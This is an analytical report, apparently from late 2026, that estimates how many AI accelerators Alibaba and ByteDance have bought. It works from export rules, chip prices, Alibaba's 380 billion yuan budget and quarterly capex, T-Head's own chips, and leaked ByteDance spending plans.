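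The 38% premium shouldn't be applied to cheaper chips. In the H100 estimate, the eight GPUs cost $195,000 and the server about $270,000, so everything else cost about $75,000. Eight H20s at $12,000 each cost $96,000. If the rest of the server still costs $75,000, the server costs about $171,000, a premium of 78%. Accelerators then make up 56% of the server's cost, compared with 72% for the H100 server.

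### Which Nvidia chips the US and China allow

As of early December 2026, the H200 is the most powerful Nvidia chip that the US and Chinese governments both allow Chinese companies to buy. However, purchases require separate permission from each government, and Nvidia has stopped supplying the chip.

The US Commerce Department has reviewed applications to export the H200 and comparable chips case by case since January 2026. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) lists conditions including third-party testing and safeguards against remote use by prohibited parties. The US government approved sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Blackwell chips such as the B300 remain banned.

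Beijing has approved H200 imports only in small numbers. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries in August. He wrote that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. About 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

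On November 17 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She didn't give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia has also left these sales out of its forecast for the next quarter (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. At $20,000 each, that is at most about 120,000 H200s, a fifth of the reported Hong Kong stock. If the stock figure is right, most of those chips must have been sold in other quarters or by other sellers. Nvidia's latest sales are therefore a poor basis for estimating how many H200s Chinese companies have paid for.

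The US began requiring a license for the H20 in April 2025, and Nvidia said in July that it would receive licenses to resume sales. Epoch AI's spending data show only about $0.2 billion of H20 purchases in the third quarter of 2025 and none in the fourth. Beijing has since urged Chinese technology companies not to use the chip, according to *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia's advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers* (Gao, 2026).

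### Tariffs, dealers and scarcity

Nvidia sent the licensed H200s through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). If the buyer paid the full tariff, a $20,000 chip would cost $25,000.

Buying from a dealer costs much more. In October 2026 a Chinese university named a supplier for two H200 plug-in cards, which are somewhat slower than the H200s in an eight-chip server, at 437,350 yuan (about $64,000) each. If that included value-added tax, the pre-tax price was about $57,000, still more than twice $25,000. The difference presumably reflects scarcity, the dealer's margin and the tiny order. The award doesn't show that the supplier delivered the cards. EconoTimes also found a late-October quote for an eight-chip H200 server at roughly three times the price of a year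 earlier, but there is no evidence in the quote that anyone paid that price.

Prices for banned chips have risen even faster. A B300 server cost about 4 million yuan around the end of 2025, and grey-market prices for Nvidia's chips more than doubled over the next six months, according to TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026). Ferreira (2026) reported in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* that by late November sellers were asking up to $3.4 million for one. That is about 23 million yuan, or five to six times the American price.

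Even the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, became more expensive. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, found that A100 servers had tripled in price to as much as $82,000, or about $10,000 per chip if a server holds eight. A new A100 without a server cost a similar amount in 2023.

These prices are a poor guide to what Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance pay through official channels. For example, 10,000 H200s at $25,000 each would cost $250 million. Dividing that by the university's price of $64,000 would give about 3,900 chips, less than half the true number. A dealer's price makes sense only for spending that goes through dealers, and estimates of how many chips smugglers bring in vary widely. The error can go the other way for chips Alibaba designs for itself, since it pays roughly what they cost to make.

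### The same budget spent on H20s and H200s

ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, counts 1,495,352 H20s in China, worth 223,658 H100e. One H20 is therefore worth about 0.15 H100e.

To show how much this matters, the table gives the number of bare chips ByteDance could buy if it spent its whole 2026 budget for AI processors on one type. That budget is reportedly 85 billion yuan (about $12.3 billion), according to SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending* (2025). The comparison is hypothetical, since ByteDance couldn't have bought H20s or H200s in these numbers in 2026.

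| Chip and price | Chips bought | H100e bought |
|---|---|---|
| H20 at $12,000 | 1,025,000 | 153,000 |
| Ascend 910C at $26,000 | 473,000 | 363,000 |
| H200 at $20,000 | 615,000 | 615,000 |
| H200 at $25,000, with the tariff | 492,000 | 492,000 |
| H200 at $64,000, the university's price | 192,000 | 192,000 |

At $20,000 each, H200s get a buyer 40% fewer chips than the same budget spent on H20s, but four times the H100e. Even at the university's price, they provide about a quarter more H100e than H20s. According to Epoch AI's price comparison, a dollar spent on H20s in 2024 and 2025 bought only 31–32% as much calculating speed as a dollar spent on H100s at their 2025 price of $26,000.

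The H20 is more useful than this suggests, because H100e doesn't count memory speed, which Nvidia cut much less than calculating speed. Memory speed often matters more for generating text, since the chip has to keep reading the model's parameters. An H20 can read about 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.3 for an H100 and 4.8 for an H200. In the example, the H20s would have a quarter of the H100e of the H200s bought at $20,000 each, but about 40% more total memory speed. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for running models.

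That advantage is smaller once server costs are included. The H20s would fill about 128,000 eight-chip servers and the H200s about 77,000. If the other parts cost $75,000 per server, the H20s would need $3.8 billion more equipment than the H200s, and more space. They would also be much slower at training and at reading long prompts, which depend more on calculating speed.

According to a report by The Information, described in Chen's *Tencent, Alibaba buy Nvidia GPUs from ByteDance stockpile, report says*, Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first quarter of 2025, many of them a version with the memory used in Blackwell chips, which is better than the standard H20's. The upgrade presumably raised the price without changing the H100e, so the chip would look like worse value by this measure.

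Nvidia probably never filled most of those orders. At $12,000 each, $16 billion would buy about 1.3 million H20s, almost as many as China received in total. Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent only about $4.4 billion on H20s that quarter, and the US restricted exports in April.

### The move to Chinese chips

Chinese companies plan to spend a larger share of their accelerator budgets on domestic products. In a Bloomberg Intelligence survey of 60 executives, which Gao reported in July 2026, respondents said that share was 30% and would be 46% over the next 12 months.

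The survey is only indirect evidence about Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance because it covered software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies, many of which probably buy far fewer chips or rent them. Its percentages are also shares of spending, so they don't directly give shares of chips or computing power. Still, Beijing is also pushing for domestic chips. It plans to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centers over five years, with domestic companies supplying at least 80% of core technologies such as chips.

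This shift can raise or lower the H100e that a budget buys, depending on which foreign chips the domestic ones replace. Suppose the domestic chips are all Ascend 910Cs, at $34,000 per H100e. If the foreign chips are H200s, at $20,000 per H100e, raising the domestic share from 30% to 46% reduces the H100e per dollar by about 8%. If they are H20s, at $80,000 per H100e, the same change increases it by about 15%. An estimate that assumed every company was still buying H20s would therefore underestimate computing power, even if it had the right budget and chip share.

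### Rising memory prices

Memory prices affect the estimate by changing the cost of both the accelerator and the rest of the server. Gao reports that a global shortage is making high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory inside accelerators, a bottleneck for Chinese chip companies. In the survey, 80% of executives said their infrastructure spending was over budget for 2026, mostly because of the high cost of AI projects. If higher prices caused the overrun, the extra money may not have bought more chips.

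Epoch AI puts the normal cost of high-bandwidth memory at $10–20 per gigabyte. At $15, the 141 gigabytes in an H200 cost about $2,100. If the price of memory doubled and Nvidia passed on only the extra cost, the price of a $20,000 H200 would rise by 11%, to about $22,100. If Nvidia kept a gross margin of 75% on the extra cost, the increase would be four times as large, about $8,500 or 42%.

A rise in the price of ordinary memory also reduces the chips' share of a server's price. The GPUs in an H100 server account for about 72% of its price. If memory and the other components that make up the remaining 28% became 50% more expensive, the server would cost 14% more and the GPUs' share would fall to about 64%. Dividing the higher server spending by the old server price would then overestimate the number of chips by 14%.

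The same correction works for any price increase:

growth in chips = growth in spending ÷ growth in price

Growth in the number of servers bought is spending growth divided by price growth, with both written as multiples, so a 50% increase is 1.5. If a company spends 50% more on AI servers and they cost 25% more, it gets 20% more servers. If prices rise by 50% and its spending by only 25%, it gets 17% fewer. At the tripled H200 quote from October 2026, a company would have to triple its spending to buy the same number of servers as a year earlier.

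Memory probably explains only a small part of that tripling. The price of old A100 servers tripled too, although their makers had paid for the memory in them years before. Higher resale values for used memory may have contributed, but a shortage of Nvidia chips is more likely to be the main cause. Memory could account for much more of the price increase for official purchases and Chinese accelerators, where dealers' markups matter less.

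## Alibaba: the 380 billion yuan budget

On 24 February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan, then about $53 billion, in cloud computing and AI infrastructure over the next three years. Alibaba (2025) said this was more than it had spent on AI and cloud computing in the previous ten years.

Alibaba didn't say what share of the money would buy accelerators, how much it would spend each year, or how much of the infrastructure would be outside China. It also gave no start date, but this matters less because the three years end in early 2028 on any reasonable reading. The missing accelerator share is the most serious gap for a chip estimate. "Cloud computing" covers ordinary servers as well as AI servers, so the same 380 billion yuan could buy very different numbers of accelerators.

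Unlike ordinary capex, the budget covers only cloud and AI, so there is no need to subtract spending on supermarkets, warehouses and offices before applying a chip share.

By August 2026 the 380 billion yuan was worth $56.4 billion, according to Reuters' *Alibaba profit falls 75% after ramping up AI infrastructure spending* (2026). Because the yuan has strengthened, the budget can buy about 6% more of any chip with a fixed dollar price.

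### Talk of raising it, then of cutting

In November 2025 Alibaba's management suggested on an earnings call that 380 billion yuan might be "on the low side", according to a machine-written summary published by MarketBeat (2025). Management did not set a new budget on the call, and in August 2026 the chief executive, Eddie Wu, was still measuring the company's spending against 380 billion.

Alibaba also had a longer-term target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centers worldwide by 2032. At Epoch AI's figure of about $30 billion per gigawatt of site power for American data centers, 20 gigawatts would cost $600 billion, more than ten times the three-year budget. The real cost would be lower, because the target presumably includes data centers that Alibaba already has, and many of them hold ordinary servers.

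On 19 November 2026, three days after the United States announced new export rules on computing power, Wu said that Alibaba might lower its 20-gigawatt target and that capex might fall somewhat, according to 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reported that the possible cut applied to both the long-term building target and the overall investment plan. Neither article includes a new figure or reports a cut to the 380 billion yuan budget.

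Lowering the 380 billion yuan figure because of these remarks would probably be a mistake. Alibaba has already spent more than half of it, and in both accounts Wu expects the heaviest investment in 2027 and the first half of 2028. Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) instead reports him saying that Alibaba is moving past its period of heaviest investment. That may be a translation error, since 凤凰网 also reports the later peak and quotes Wu's dates directly.

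Alibaba raised 80 billion Hong Kong dollars (about 70 billion yuan) by selling new shares in August 2026, and said it would spend all of it on AI, mostly on infrastructure. The money raised is a source of funds for the investment, so adding it to the 380 billion yuan could count the same spending twice.

### Spending up to September 2026

Alibaba reports capex every quarter for the whole group. The figures measure cash paid, unlike Tencent's, which count assets added.

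| Period | Group capex, billion yuan | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 38.7 | – |
| July–September 2025 | 31.5 | – |
| October 2025–March 2026 (estimate for two quarters) | about 52 | – |
| April–June 2026 | 67.7 | +75% |
| July–September 2026 | 50.5 | +60% |
| Total | about 240 | – |

The April–June figures come from Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), and the July–September figures come from 东方财富网's summary of that quarter's results, *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). The table leaves out the five weeks between the budget announcement and the end of March 2025.

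The 52 billion is an estimate based on Wu's statement in August 2026 that Alibaba had spent half of the 380 billion. Half is 190 billion, and subtracting the 137.9 billion spent in the three reported quarters up to June 2026 leaves 52 billion. Reuters's description of the half as money spent "this year" under a plan for 2026–29 can't be right, because spending 190 billion in the first half of 2026 would have required 122 billion in January–March, almost twice as much as in the following quarter.

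The 52 billion could be off by about 15 billion. Wu was presumably counting only AI and cloud spending, which would make group capex higher. He may also have been counting from February 2025, which would mean some of the money belongs to an earlier period. An error of 15 billion would change the total by about 6%, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the chip share. Alibaba's results for the two quarters would show the actual figure.

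#### Removing retail and logistics

The group's capex also pays for its supermarkets, logistics and other businesses. Leaving out office campuses lowers capex for April–June 2026 by only 18 million yuan, from 67.678 billion to 67.660 billion.

The best evidence for the rest is a statement by Toby Xu, the chief financial officer, that Alibaba had spent about 120 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over the four quarters to September 2025. Group capex in the last two of those quarters was 70.2 billion. If the group spent no more than that in the first two, its total for the year was at most 140.4 billion, and at least 85% of it went to AI and cloud. The share was probably higher, since spending was rising. The calculation below uses 92%, with a range of 85–98%.

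On that basis, Alibaba spent about 221 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure between April 2025 and September 2026. That is 58% of the budget in half the allotted time. At the average pace of the last two quarters, its spending would reach 380 billion yuan around the middle of 2027, more than six months early.

### Why capex grew faster than chip purchases

Alibaba attributed the 75% rise in April–June 2026 to fluctuations in its purchasing cycles, more central processors (CPUs) for AI agents, and higher prices for many kinds of chip components. For July–September, it listed a faster expansion of computing capacity first, followed by the same three reasons.

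Only the expansion of capacity clearly indicates more accelerators, and even then only indirectly. New capacity also needs buildings, power equipment and networks, and Alibaba often pays for a building well before filling it with servers. Chips could therefore be a small share of spending in a quarter with a lot of construction and a large share in the next.

Alibaba didn't say how much component prices had risen. If its servers cost 25% more than a year earlier, the 75% increase in spending in April–June would have bought 40% more servers, and the 60% increase in July–September would have bought 28% more.

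Spending on CPU servers lowers the share of capex that goes to AI chips. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps, do much of their work on CPUs, such as running code or opening web pages. Alibaba's capex for April–June 2026 was 29 billion yuan higher than a year earlier. If a third of this increase, 9.7 billion, went to CPU servers without accelerators, and accelerators took 30% of the remaining capex, they would take only 26% of the total.

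Together these effects can account for most of the headline growth. Without the 9.7 billion yuan for CPU servers, spending in April–June rose by 50% instead of 75%. If accelerator prices rose by 25%, Alibaba bought only 20% more accelerators. Both inputs are invented, but neither is extreme. With these inputs, an analyst who assumed that chip purchases had also risen by 75% would greatly overestimate the increase.

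Alibaba's revenue also suggests that much of its new equipment is not for AI. In July–September 2026, AI-related products brought in 17.9 billion yuan of the cloud segment's 61.0 billion, or 29%. That revenue had more than doubled in a year, so it accounted for at least 9 billion of the segment's 21 billion yuan of growth, or about 42%. Revenue is only a rough guide to equipment, partly because it may not fully count the computing power Alibaba uses to develop its own Qwen models. But AI products may have supplied less than half of the growth, so it seems unlikely that almost all of the spending went to AI servers.

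#### Payments ahead of delivery

Alibaba's purchasing is uneven, so any single quarter is a poor basis for a forecast. Multiplying quarterly capex by four gives 271 billion yuan a year based on April–June, but 202 billion based on July–September.

Alibaba's balance sheet suggests that some of its April–June spending was for equipment that had not yet arrived. The book value of its property and equipment rose by 29.8 billion yuan during the quarter, after depreciation and similar charges of 11.8 billion. Alibaba therefore added about 41.6 billion of new assets, but it paid out 67.7 billion. A long-term balance sheet item that includes prepayments also rose by 24.4 billion, nearly enough to account for the 26.1 billion difference.

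This is a good reason to treat the April–June figure as spending on chips that Alibaba had ordered, some of which it hadn't yet received. It isn't proof, because the item also includes other assets, and Alibaba may have received some equipment before paying for it.

### T-Head chips enter the accounts at cost

Alibaba designs some of its own accelerators, called Zhenwu, through its T-Head unit. An estimate has to price these chips differently from the ones Alibaba buys, because the group's accounts record them at what they cost to make.

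Suppose T-Head pays its manufacturers 35,000 yuan for a finished chip and charges Alibaba's cloud unit 60,000. The 25,000 yuan of profit is a transfer within the group, so the group's combined accounts remove it, and the chip adds about 35,000 yuan to capex. Companies normally record engineers' salaries as research expenses in the year they pay them, not as capex.

If an outside seller would have kept a fraction m of the price as gross margin, then the number of chips per yuan at cost, compared with the number at the market price, is

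1 ÷ (1 − m)

A yuan buys twice as many chips if the margin is 50%, and about 1.4 times as many if it is 30%. Wu supported the general point in August 2026, when he told analysts that replacing purchased chips with Alibaba's own would bring "substantially higher gross margin".

The cost of a Zhenwu chip is not public, so this estimate starts from a comparable chip, Cambricon's Siyuan 590, which sold for an average of 58,760 yuan in 2025. At a 50% margin, a chip with that price would cost about 29,000 yuan to make. The calculation below therefore uses a low value of 30,000 yuan per Zhenwu, a central value of 40,000, and a high value of 60,000, which assumes Alibaba saves nothing by making its own chip.

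Alibaba may also spend money on building up T-Head's supply well before any chips arrive. Wu said that Alibaba would invest more actively in Chinese computing power and the supply chain behind it, which could include paying manufacturers to reserve or expand capacity.

#### How many Zhenwu chips Alibaba keeps

T-Head had shipped more than 560,000 Zhenwu chips in total by July 2026, according to *阿里平头哥真武 AI 芯片累计出货超 56 万片，开源 T-Head SAIL 软件栈* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Alibaba could have owned at most about that many of these chips at the time, but the share used inside Alibaba is unknown.

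Alibaba says that more than 650 outside customers have adopted Zhenwu chips through its cloud services. These customers use the chips without owning them, so the chips still count as Alibaba's holdings.

Other customers may have bought their chips. 第一财经's *阿里云张翅：超10万卡平头哥真武芯片已在金融行业部署* (2026) reported in June that the financial industry had deployed more than 100,000 Zhenwu cards. Banks often want to keep computers on their own premises, so many of these cards could have been sold. Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth* reports that Alibaba also earns some revenue from "compute equipment solutions", which it separates from its recurring cloud revenue. The cost of equipment sold to a customer would normally be a cost of sales, and an estimate of Alibaba's holdings should exclude both the chips and the money.

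If the financial industry bought all 100,000 of its cards and no other customers bought any, Alibaba would have kept about 460,000 chips, or 82%. If other industries also bought large numbers, it could have kept fewer than half. T-Head's planned stock market listing may allow a better estimate, because a prospectus would probably show how much T-Head sells to its parent, Alibaba. Alibaba's chief financial officer said in November that T-Head had filed a confidential application.

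#### How fast the chips are

T-Head describes the performance of each new Zhenwu chip as a multiple of the previous one's. *持续炸场！中国最独特的芯片公司，亮剑了* (华商韬略, 2026) reports that the M890, launched in May 2026, has three times the performance of its predecessor. *平头哥发布新一代AI芯片真武V900，明春上市* (赵, 2026) reports that the V900, due on sale in the first quarter of 2027, has three times the performance of the M890 and ranks among the leading Chinese AI chips.

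These multiples allow a rough guess at each chip's H100e. If the V900 only matches Huawei's Ascend 910C, at 0.77 H100e, then the M890 is worth about 0.26 and its predecessor about 0.09. If the V900 is twice as fast as the 910C, the older chips are worth about 0.5 and 0.17. The guess assumes that the "performance" multiples compare calculating speeds at the same precision, which is far from certain for a marketing claim. For example, the V900 can calculate with 4-bit numbers, and comparing its 4-bit speed with an older chip's 8-bit speed would exaggerate the gain.

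Most of the 560,000 chips were probably the older type, because the M890 had been out for only two months. The calculation uses an average of 0.2 H100e per Zhenwu chip, with a range of 0.1 to 0.3.

### From yuan to chips

The following inputs are assumptions, apart from the estimated 240 billion yuan of group capex.

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and cloud part of group capex | 85% | 92% | 98% |
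| Chip share of AI and cloud spending | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| T-Head's part of accelerator spending | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Cost of a Zhenwu chip, yuan | 60,000 | 40,000 | 30,000 |
| H100e per Zhenwu chip | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Price of a purchased bare chip, yuan | 150,000 | 120,000 | 80,000 |
| H100e per purchased chip | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The central chip share of 30% is the figure for Microsoft and Meta in 2024. The high share is about what it would be for an American data center used only for AI. The low share allows for cheaper chips and many ordinary servers.

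For purchased chips, 120,000 yuan is the reported price of an Ascend 910B, and 80,000 yuan is slightly below the usual price of an H20. At 7 yuan to the dollar, the price and speed together imply a cost per H100e of about $71,000 in the low case, $43,000 in the central case and $23,000 in the high case. The low case is about as expensive per H100e as the H20, and the central case falls between the Ascend 910B and 910C. The high case is close to the H200 at official prices, and would require Alibaba to have bought many powerful chips cheaply, perhaps for data centers outside China.

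T-Head's share is 15% in every case because its shipments limit how large the share can be. In the high case, 15% already pays for 470,000 Zhenwu chips, most of what T-Head had shipped by July.

For spending between April 2025 and September 2026, the central calculation is:

240 billion × 0.92 × 0.30 ≈ 66.2 billion yuan spent on accelerators

Zhenwu: 66.2 billion × 0.15 ÷ 40,000 ≈ 248,000 chips, × 0.2 ≈ 50,000 H100e

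Purchased: 66.2 billion × 0.85 ÷ 120,000 ≈ 469,000 chips, × 0.4 ≈ 188,000 H100e

This comes to about 720,000 accelerators, equivalent to about 240,000 H100e. The calculation for the budget works the same way but starts from 380 billion yuan and omits the 0.92 factor, since the budget already excludes retail.

| Result | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators paid for, April 2025–September 2026 | 330,000 | 720,000 | 1.5 million |
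| The same in H100e | 80,000 | 240,000 | 640,000 |
| Accelerators from the 380 billion yuan budget | 620,000 | 1.2 million | 2.4 million |
| The same in H100e | 150,000 | 410,000 | 1.0 million |

The highest H100e figure for actual spending is eight times the lowest, but those extremes occur only if every input is favorable or every input is unfavorable. If the input errors are independent, the standard rule for combining them gives a narrower range of roughly 430,000 to 1.15 million accelerators, or 130,000 to 410,000 H100e. This range is still wide enough that the central figure shouldn't be quoted without it.

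The inputs aren't fully independent, though. Expensive chips tend to provide more H100e each and to take a larger share of a data center's cost, so the extreme cases are probably even less likely.

#### How much T-Head changes the answer

Using a market price of 80,000 yuan for each Zhenwu chip, instead of 40,000, would cut the estimated number of these chips from 248,000 to 124,000. The estimated total number of accelerators would fall by 17% and the H100e by about 10%.

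The number of Zhenwu chips that Alibaba keeps has a similar effect on the chip count but a smaller one on computing power. If Alibaba bought 450,000 of them for itself over the period at 40,000 yuan each, they would take 18 billion yuan of the accelerator budget, and the remaining 48 billion would buy about 402,000 other chips. The total would rise from about 720,000 to 850,000 chips, but computing power would rise only from about 240,000 to 250,000 H100e. At these prices, a Zhenwu chip costs a third as much as a purchased one and is half as fast, so the gain in computing power per yuan is modest.

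#### From purchases to holdings

The results for actual spending estimate how many chips Alibaba paid for, and it could own fewer or more. If Alibaba had received no equipment by the end of September for the 26 billion yuan it apparently prepaid in April–June 2026, the central count would be about 80,000 chips too high. But the count excludes accelerators Alibaba already owned in April 2025, including early Zhenwu chips and Nvidia chips from before the latest restrictions. This older fleet could be sizable, though Alibaba spent less than 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud in the previous decade and probably put a smaller share of it into accelerators.

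#### The rest of the budget

The central figure of 410,000 H100e for the whole budget is based on Alibaba continuing to buy the same mix of chips, so it is probably too low if T-Head's plans work out. Wu expects T-Head to supply the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips after 2027, and other Chinese suppliers to provide more of the chips that run finished models. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reported that he expects T-Head's production to ramp up in 2027 or 2028.

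About 159 billion yuan of the budget remained at the end of September 2026. If 30% of that went to accelerators, Alibaba would have about 48 billion yuan to spend on them. Spending it all on V900s, at 80,000 yuan and 0.77 H100e per chip, would buy about 600,000 chips, or 460,000 H100e. The last 42% of the budget would then buy almost twice as much computing power as the first 58%, and the whole budget would buy about 700,000 H100e.

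That is an optimistic case, since Alibaba can't buy the V900 in quantity before 2027 and may have spent the 380 billion yuan by the middle of that year. The cost is also a guess. If production is late, Alibaba may have to spend the money on weaker or more expensive chips, or delay some of it until after the three years.

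## ByteDance: working from leaked budgets

ByteDance is private and publishes no quarterly accounts, so even its capex is uncertain. The estimate of Alibaba's capex over 18 months is probably right to within about 6%, but figures for ByteDance's capex in 2026 alone range from 160 billion to about 470 billion yuan. All of them come from unnamed people who spoke to journalists.

The research firm Rhodium Group expects Chinese companies to spend 932 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in 2026, but the forecast covers 13 listed firms (Stan, 2026, *China's AI financing gap*). ByteDance isn't listed, so subtracting the spending of Alibaba, Tencent and the others from that total won't show how much ByteDance spends.

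### The reports in order

| Year of spending | Amount | When reported | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 80 billion yuan ($11 billion) | – | spent | AI |
| 2025 | about 150 billion yuan ($21 billion) | December 2025 | spent, with the year almost over | AI or all capex |
| 2025 | $25 billion | May 2026 | spent | all capex |
| 2026 | 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) | December 2025 | preliminary plan | all capex, mostly AI |
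| 2026 | over 200 billion yuan ($30 billion) | 9 May 2026 | plan | all capex, described as AI infrastructure |
| 2026 | up to $70 billion (470 billion yuan) | 27 May 2026 | under discussion | all capex, for data centers and other AI infrastructure |
| 2027 | up to $100 billion | May 2026 | possible if the economy is favorable | AI or all capex |

The Financial Times reported the 160 billion yuan plan, which Pandaily's *ByteDance Plans RMB 160 Billion in Capital Spending for 2026* describes as preliminary and mostly for AI infrastructure. The 150 billion yuan for 2025 comes from the same Financial Times report. SiliconANGLE describes it as spending on AI infrastructure, while Chang and Hsiao's *ByteDance reportedly to increase 2026 capex with major focus on AI chips* describes it as capital spending.

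*ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) cites two people who compared the company's new plan of more than 200 billion yuan with the earlier 160 billion, which they called AI capex. One of them attributed the increase partly to the rising cost of memory chips. If that made AI servers 10% more expensive, 25% more money would buy only about 14% more of them.

Eighteen days later, Bloomberg reported that ByteDance was discussing capex of as much as $70 billion for 2026, more than double its 2025 capex (Bloomberg Law, *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push*, 2026). The $25 billion figure for 2025 comes from a summary, *ByteDance Proposes $70 B AI Capex, Amplifying Competition with Microsoft*, which also reports that ByteDance reviews the preliminary 2026 figure every quarter and could go up to $100 billion in 2027. In September, 丁 (2026), in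 *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*, still described the $70 billion as under consideration. The same article is the source of the 80 billion yuan figure for 2024.

It is unclear whether any of these figures includes sites outside China. Servers that ByteDance buys and installs abroad should count as capex, but much of its rent on foreign data centers would not.

### How much weight to give an anonymous report

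Repeats add no evidence. SiliconANGLE, Pandaily, and Chang and Hsiao all relied on the Financial Times, so they amount to one report.

Retelling can also introduce mistakes. Simonetta's *ByteDance ready to invest USD 70 billion in data centres and AI* spreads Bloomberg's $70 billion over 2026 and 2027, but Bloomberg wrote "this year". Two years of spending would average $35 billion a year, which is close to the 200 billion yuan plan but only 1.4 times the $25 billion that ByteDance reportedly spent in 2025, rather than more than double.

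One report gave a minimum, "more than 200 billion yuan," and the other gave a maximum, "as much as $70 billion," so both would have been accurate if ByteDance ended up spending $45 billion.

Two sources may also be measuring different things. In April 2026 the business news outlet 第一财经 reported that ByteDance's net profit had fallen by more than 70% in 2025, to a little over $9 billion by 丁's calculation. Bloomberg's sources put the year's profit at roughly $50 billion. Li Liang, a vice president of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, responded to the first report that the operating margin had slipped only slightly and that profit had grown, excluding changes in the cost of preferred shares and stock options. So a large accounting charge may explain most of the fivefold gap. Leaked capex figures could differ for similar reasons, such as whether they count leases.

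### Could differences of scope explain the gap?

The increase from 160 to 200 billion yuan could come entirely from a difference in what the two figures cover. If AI makes up 80% of ByteDance's capex, 160 billion of AI spending and 200 billion of total spending are the same budget. However, Feng's sources presented it as a real increase.

The gap between 200 billion yuan and $70 billion is much harder to explain. Bloomberg's sources may have been counting something extra, and the two figures for 2025 give a rough idea of how much. Bloomberg's $25 billion is about $4 billion, or 17%, more than the Financial Times's 150 billion yuan. Raising the 200 billion yuan plan by 17% gives about $35 billion, only half of $70 billion. The $25 billion is itself uncertain, because "more than double" would fit any 2025 figure below $35 billion. But even starting from $35 billion, the same method brings the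 2026 plan to only about $49 billion.

Non-AI spending could account for the gap only if it reached about $40 billion in 2026, more than ByteDance's entire capex in 2025. Spending abroad is a more likely explanation. Asia Tech Review's *ByteDance hikes its AI spending to $70 billion in 2026* mentions a further $25 billion commitment in Southeast Asia for TikTok. However, adding the full amount to the 200 billion yuan plan gives only $55 billion, and ByteDance will probably spread a commitment of that size over several years.

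Scope can therefore explain part of the difference, but probably not most of it. More likely, the 200 billion yuan was a plan that could be increased, and the $70 billion was the top of a range that ByteDance hadn't yet agreed to spend.

### Signs of what ByteDance really spent

*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, calls ByteDance the largest spender among Chinese technology companies. Alibaba spent 118 billion yuan between April and September 2026, an annual pace of about 236 billion. If ByteDance was spending faster than that, it would exceed the 200 billion yuan minimum. This is a useful hint, but SemiAnalysis may be relying on the leaked figures.

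By early September, ByteDance had also lined up a $29.6 billion loan, though the parties hadn't yet signed, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026). It first sought about $20 billion and raised the amount because banks were so keen to lend. The money was for general corporate purposes. The loan makes a very large budget easier to afford, but it doesn't show how many chips ByteDance bought.

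Profit is an even weaker guide. Net profit for the first half of 2026 fell by a single-digit percentage to $20 billion as AI investment rose, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. A company deducts the cost of its servers from profit gradually, so if ByteDance bought $10 billion of servers and wrote them off over five years, its profit would fall by only about $1 billion in the first six months. The fall in profit also reflects salaries, electricity and rent.

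### ByteDance's chip share

The most useful leaked detail is the chip budget. The Financial Times's sources said that 85 billion yuan of the planned 160 billion, or 53%, was for AI processors. This share is far above the 30% for Microsoft and Meta in 2024, but a little below CoreWeave's likely 57–68%.

A high share makes sense because ByteDance, like CoreWeave, rents most of its buildings. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that it rents nearly all of its data center capacity in China.

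Chinese data centers are also cheap to build. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a campus whose developer delivered the first phase at a fifth of American costs. One of ByteDance's own projects is similarly cheap. The company is investing $614 million in a center with 15,604 server cabinets of 12 kilowatts each, according to the South China Morning Post. The cabinets total 187 megawatts, so the center costs about $3.3 billion per gigawatt, compared with about $14 billion in the United States for the building, its equipment and land. The $614 million can't cover a full set of AI servers, which would cost about $5.6 billion at American prices.

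At a fifth of the American cost, the building would add only $2.8 billion to the $30 billion of hardware per gigawatt, so hardware would make up 91% of the total. If accelerators are 57% of the hardware cost, as in the American breakdown, they would be about 52% of the data center's cost. A chip share of 53% is therefore plausible for a Chinese company even if it pays for its own buildings, provided that nearly all its capex is for AI.

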